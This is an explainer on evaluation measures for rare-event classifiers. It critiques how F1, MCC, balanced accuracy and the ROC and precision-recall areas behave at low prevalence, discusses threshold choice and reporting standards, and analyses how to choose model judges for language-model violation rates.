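*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* simulates how the best threshold changes as an event becomes extremely rare. Each class keeps its own score distribution throughout, and only the number of negatives per positive changes. With moderately separated classes, the threshold that maximizes F1 rises from 0.55 at 1% prevalence to 0.99 at one in a million. The Matthews correlation coefficient behaves almost identically. The paper calls this a structural collapse and recommends against using either measure to set thresholds.

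The algebra behind this claim is faulty. Its formula for F1 leaves the missed positives out of the denominator, and the final condition does not follow from the step before it. Differentiating the correct formula gives this condition for the best threshold:

likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold = sensitivity / (false-positive rate + prior odds)

As prevalence falls, the prior odds shrink and the right-hand side grows, so the best threshold does rise on a fixed scale of scores. But for the distributions in the simulation, it rises only from 0.62 to 0.87. The wider range in the paper probably comes from small samples, which contained at most 100 positives, and 20 at the lowest prevalence levels. The results for balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, also suggest this. Its best threshold should be 0.39 at every prevalence, but the paper reports a range from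 0.24 to 0.60.

A sensible user would also want some of this rise. A score of 0.62 means a 30% chance of the event at 1% prevalence but about 1 in 23,000 at one in a million, so any fixed cost ratio would require a higher threshold. The paper's loan default data show the same effect. When the paper reduced the share of defaults from 6.6% to 0.1%, the threshold with the best F1 was above 0.70 in many resamples, but a score of 0.70 means only a 3% probability of default after correcting for the new prevalence.

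After this correction, the stronger objection to F1 is that the trade-off it implies between misses and false alarms changes as the event becomes rarer. In the simulation with moderate separation, the best probability threshold falls from 30% to 3%. This implies that a miss goes from being as bad as about 2 false alarms to being as bad as about 30, although the actual harm from each error hasn't changed. Sensitivity at the best threshold falls from 54% to 5%. The paper's replacement measure keeps the score threshold steady, but only by assuming, as Youden's J does, that a miss becomes worse in proportion to the event's rarity.

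### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to keep the default threshold of 0.5. Elkan explains that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so use 0.5 implicitly, which is right only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. The effect of the default also depends on the prevalence in the training data. If the model with normal scores learned calibrated probabilities at 1% prevalence, 0.5 would correspond to a score of 3.3, and the model would find 10 of 100 positives with 5 false alarms. If it learned them from balanced data, 0.5 would correspond to a score of 1, and the model would find 84 positives with 1,571 false alarms.

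A fixed threshold can also distort comparisons between models. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed papers from three machine-learning venues and found that most relied on a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked cases. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested whether knowledge from a language model improves predictions of diabetes when prevalence rises from 21% in the training data to 50% in the test data. At a threshold of 0.5, the added knowledge raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.65, but recalibrating the original model without it raised F1 to 0.72. The paper concludes that the apparent gain came from the threshold.

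Another mistake is to tune the threshold on an enriched test set without adjusting for prevalence. With normal scores, balanced data and a miss weighted as 20 false alarms, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is −0.5. At 1% prevalence, that threshold would flag about 6,840 of 9,900 negatives and produce nearly six times the loss of the best threshold for that prevalence. An evaluator can still use an enriched set by taking only the sensitivity and false-positive rate at each threshold from it and weighting them by the prevalence in use. Rules that fix one of those rates, such as the 90% recall in the RARE25 challenge, need no adjustment as long as the rates stay the same in use.

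Choosing the threshold on the test data inflates the reported results, especially when there are few positives. Suppose a test set has 20 positives and the evaluator sets the threshold at the second-lowest of their scores, so the classifier finds 19 of them and the measured sensitivity is 95%. On new cases of the same kind, the expected sensitivity is 19/21, or 90.5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. The true value could be anywhere from 75% to 99%.

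Course slides from SLDS LMU, the statistical learning group at the University of Munich, recommend measuring the cost at many thresholds, either on validation data or by cross-validation. Cross-validation uses every positive case both to choose the threshold and, in a different round, to check it. If two thresholds have the same cost, the slides recommend the one with the wider range of low-cost thresholds around it, because a small error in placing the threshold raises the cost less there.

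## Choosing and reporting measures

After fixing the threshold, an evaluator must choose which measures to report. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, argue that this choice should depend on the classifier's purpose, not on what other researchers in the field use. They ranked four classification methods on two public data sets using ten measures, and the rankings differed greatly between measures.

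### Four purposes

The table matches four common questions to the figures that answer them.

| Question | Figures to use | Invented classifier at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two classifiers separates the classes better, if each has its own test set? | Sensitivity and specificity, or Youden's J | 80% and 95%, or 0.75 |
| Which classifier is best for one population? | Cost of all errors at that population's prevalence | 895 per 10,000 cases, if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms |
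| How much work will the alarms bring? | Alarms per 1,000 cases, and false alarms per true one | 57.5 and 6.2 |
| What does a positive result mean for this person? | Posterior probability, from the person's own prior | 13.9% for a prior of 1% |

Many papers instead report a single summary score, usually balanced accuracy, F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), or the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve. None of these shows how much work the positive results will create or how likely a positive result is to be correct.

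### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the MCC

Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The invented classifier scores 87.5% and the always-no rule scores 50%. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, where J is Youden's J, so the two measures rank classifiers in the same order. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy over accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

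A classifier can have a high balanced accuracy even if most of the cases it flags are false alarms. Hand and colleagues imagine a fraud detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, so its balanced accuracy is also 99%. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.24 for the invented classifier. F1 leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If the evaluator called the 9,900 ordinary cases positive, the same classifier would have an F1 of 0.97. Macro-F1, the average of the two scores, is 0.61.

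The MCC is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 0.32 for the invented classifier, whichever class counts as positive. With π for the prevalence and q for the share of cases flagged, the formula becomes:

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

For a rare condition this is close to the square root of J × PPV.

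Baygin and colleagues trace these measures for a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% as positives become rarer.

| Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 47% |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8% |

The MCC falls more slowly than F1 because of the square root. Between the last two rows, PPV drops to about a tenth of its value and the MCC to about a third.

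The measures can also rank two classifiers differently on the same test set. Suppose a second classifier finds 60 of the 100 positives and raises 99 false alarms, while the invented classifier finds 80 and raises 495. The second has lower balanced accuracy (0.80 against 0.875) but higher F1 (0.46 against 0.24) and MCC (0.47 against 0.32). It misses 20 more positives and avoids 396 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does less harm than about 20 false alarms. An evaluator who knows roughly how bad each error is can choose between the classifiers without any of the three scores.

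### The case for the MCC

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommend the MCC as the default measure in all fields, mainly because it is high only if sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV are all high. A high balanced accuracy guarantees that three of the four are high, and a high F1 guarantees this only for sensitivity and PPV.

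In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier finds 100 of 101 positives among 100,001 cases but also produces 5,000 false positives. Youden's J is 0.94, but the MCC is only 0.136 because just 2% of the positive results are correct. Chicco and colleagues warn against taking this low MCC to mean that the classifier is guessing randomly. A positive result makes the condition 19 times more likely, and a negative result almost rules it out, so they think the classifier could be useful for deciding who needs further tests.

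Chicco and colleagues judge a similar case more harshly. Out of 100,000 positives and 10 negatives, the classifier correctly identifies 90,000 of the positives and 9 of the negatives. Balanced accuracy is 0.90 and the MCC is 0.03. They say that this classifier performed poorly and that balanced accuracy is "clearly misleading". But with the labels swapped, it is a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity for a rare condition, a weaker version of the test they had just defended. A positive result would raise the probability of the condition from 0.01% to 0.09%, and whether that is poor depends on what the user wants to do with the result.

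Chicco and colleagues also concede three situations in which Youden's J is more suitable:

- **The test set's prevalence is unrepresentative.** They note that this is common in medical studies, where prevalence depends on how many healthy controls the researchers happened to include.
- **The classifiers come from different data sets.** A classifier with 70% sensitivity and specificity has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set. One with 80% for both has an MCC of only 0.3 at 5% prevalence, although it is better on any population.
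- **The question is how far a classifier is from guessing.** If a student copies half the answers to a yes/no exam and guesses the rest, J is 0.5 on average, however many of the right answers are "yes". The MCC can differ from 0.5 if the student says "yes" more or less often than the answer key does.

Most rare-event evaluations use enriched test sets, so they fall under the first exception. An evaluator who still wants the MCC should calculate it with the formula above, using sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence where the classifier will be used, and report that value instead of the test-set value.

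### The areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves

Balanced accuracy, F1 and the MCC measure a classifier's performance at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

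The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Evaluators usually estimate the area under it with average precision. They set the threshold at each positive's score in turn, compute the precision there and take the mean. A random ranking has an average precision close to the prevalence.

Baygin and colleagues drew scores for 100 positives and 100 negatives and found a ROC area of 0.866 and an average precision of 0.884. They then lowered the prevalence to 1% by repeating every negative 99 times. The ROC area stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell to 0.354.

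The fall would probably be steeper with real data. Copying 100 negatives cannot produce a score above the highest of the original 100, but 9,900 separate negatives would include a few that outscore nearly all the positives. The distributions behind these scores imply an average precision of about 0.12 at 1% prevalence. Evaluators who imitate a rare event by copying or reweighting a small number of negatives can therefore greatly overestimate precision. The RARE25 organizers avoided this by keeping all 23,176 normal images and drawing fewer positives.

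#### Saito and Rehmsmeier's case for precision–recall

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that readers of a ROC curve easily overlook how many false alarms a small false-positive rate produces. They simulated two classifiers, each with a ROC area of 0.8. One has "good early retrieval", meaning many of its highest-scoring cases are positive, and the other has "poor early retrieval". The table shows how many false alarms each classifier's score distributions imply for 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

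| Positives found | False alarms, good early retrieval | False alarms, poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 625 | 1,591 |
| 900 | 6,561 | 4,377 |

The area under the precision–recall curve is larger for the classifier with good early retrieval. That classifier is the right choice for someone who can accept finding half the positives, but not for someone who needs 90% of them.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also retested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. On data from a worm's genome, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program RNAmicro had the largest ROC area, 0.886. Its precision–recall area was only 0.054, about half that of MiRFinder (0.106), whose ROC area was 0.772. RNAmicro's low precision–recall area reflects many false alarms, which a reader who saw only its ROC area would not expect.

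#### McDermott and colleagues' reply

Many researchers have concluded that the precision–recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this. They write both areas as averages over thresholds set at each positive's score:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate / share flagged)

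Average precision gives errors among the highest scores far more weight than errors lower down, because it divides by the share of cases flagged. Suppose that in a test set of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, the top-ranked case is negative and the next is positive. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.005. Swapping the 80th positive, at rank 575, with a negative just above it raises average precision by about 0.0000024, some 2,000 times less. Both swaps raise the ROC area by the same tiny amount.

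McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-scoring misranked pair always raises average precision more than correcting a lower-scoring one. This fails for some rankings, such as one that begins with ten negatives, ten positives, one negative and one positive, but it holds wherever precision falls steadily down the list, as it usually does.

The choice between the ROC area and the precision–recall area depends on which errors matter, not on rarity alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used, or when misses do serious harm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend the precision–recall area when false positives are the more serious error, as when picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

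They also warn about fairness. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, they repeatedly chose the change that most improved the precision–recall area. The group with more positives gained most, and in one version the ranking within the other group got worse. On four real data sets, where the groups' prevalences were closer, the effect was milder and the results were mixed.

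McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that prefer the precision–recall area for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The advice still appears in recent papers. *VAE-Inf* (2026) calls the precision–recall area more informative for highly imbalanced data, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says much the same of the precision–recall curve.

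The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly defend the precision-recall plot, which shows the precision at any recall, while McDermott and colleagues object to ranking models by the area under it. Neither that area nor the area under the ROC curve is a good guide to a classifier that will run at one threshold, because both average over thresholds that nobody would choose. At 1% prevalence, a false-positive rate above 10% means about ten or more false alarms for every true positive, yet such rates take up nine tenths of the ROC plot's horizontal axis. If the user knows what share of positives the classifier must find, the precision at that recall is more useful than either area.

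### Balanced accuracy for choosing model judges

Developers often use a model judge to compare language models by how often their responses break a rule. The difference between two models' measured violation rates is, on average, J times the true difference. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, therefore conclude that developers should pick the judge with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy.

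The main example uses two judges and 1,000 labeled responses, 83 of which are violations. The last two rows of the table apply the same error rates to a violation rate of 0.1%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| PPV on the labeled set | 32% | 41% |
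| PPV at 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| False alarms per true alarm at 0.1% | 191 | 133 |

Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice and say that accuracy and F1 would pick the wrong judge. They support this with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In each scenario, they identified the judge whose ranking of the models was closest to the correct order, then checked whether each measure would have selected that judge.

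| Measure used to select the judge | Best judge selected | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The models' violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%, so most were far from rare. The judges' sensitivities and false-positive rates were random numbers between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than guessing. Developers usually choose between judges that are much more alike. Collot and colleagues also tried labeled sets with as few as 0.5% violations, and balanced accuracy still gave the smallest loss. But they used these sets only to score the judges, and the models' violation rates stayed the same.

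The argument from J also leaves out sampling noise. A judge that flags many responses gives a noisier estimate of each model's rate, and what matters is the size of the difference relative to the noise. For two models with similar violation rates, that ratio is proportional to:

J / √[q(1 − q)]

At any prevalence, this is proportional to the MCC, so the judge that best separates such models is the one with the highest MCC at the models' own violation rate. That judge does not always have the highest balanced accuracy.

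For judges A and B, the two criteria agree only when the violation rate is above about 7%. Suppose one model breaks the rule in 0.1% of its responses and another in 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 5.2 million responses per model with A, 4.6 million with B and 23,500 with a perfect judge. B is only slightly better than A, and neither is accurate enough for this comparison.

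Collot and colleagues' other example undermines their case for J even when violations are common. At a violation rate of 20%, one judge has 25% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity, and the other has 20% sensitivity and no false alarms. They prefer the first because its J is higher, at 0.225 against 0.20. But separating two similar models equally reliably would take about a third more responses with the first judge than with the second.

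They note, among other limitations, that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and that its error rates may differ between the models it grades. When violations are rare, a difference in error rates can outweigh the real difference in violation rates. Judge A's flag rate would be only 0.06 percentage points higher for the model with twice as many violations. If its false-positive rate were 0.1 points higher on the safer model, it would rank the two models in the wrong order.

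### What to report

A short list of figures lets readers calculate any of the measures above that depend on a single threshold. The right-hand column gives these figures for the invented classifier, assuming its users will run it where 0.1% of cases are positive.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The four counts | 80 true positives, 495 false positives, 20 false negatives, 9,405 true negatives |
| Prevalence in the test set and in the population of use, with the source of the second | 1% and 0.1%, from a labeled random sample |
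| Threshold, and how the evaluator chose it | 0.62, set on separate validation data to give a specificity of 95% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with 95% intervals | 80% (71% to 87%) and 95% (94.6% to 95.4%) |
| PPV at the prevalence of use | 1.6% (1.4% to 1.8%, if the prevalence is exactly 0.1%) |
| False alarms per true alarm in use | 62 |

Existing standards already cover much of this. Since 2015, STARD, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, has required a table that compares the test's results with those of the reference standard and so provides the four counts. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct such a table.

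*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI systems. It has 40 items, 14 of them new, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. Authors must describe the test's intended use and its place in the workflow, which readers need to work out the prevalence where the test will be used. They must also give at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, though an accuracy of 99% from a rule that never flags anything would satisfy this item.

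The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, from a 2024 guideline for prediction models, recommends reporting the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. It also recommends giving performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and explaining how any thresholds were identified. *TRIAGE*, a review of clinical AI, reports that diagnostic studies frequently omit both threshold selection and uncertainty.

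Metrics Reloaded, a set of recommendations for image analysis, matches measures to types of problem. Jaspers and colleagues followed it in the RARE25 challenge and reported the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, along with the PPV at 90% recall. They warn that even balanced accuracy may overstate a system's clinical usefulness, because a small false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

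A study could meet all of these requirements without stating the PPV or the number of false alarms per true alarm in the population where the classifier will be used. A reader can calculate both from the four counts and the prevalence in that population, provided that the error rates are the same there.
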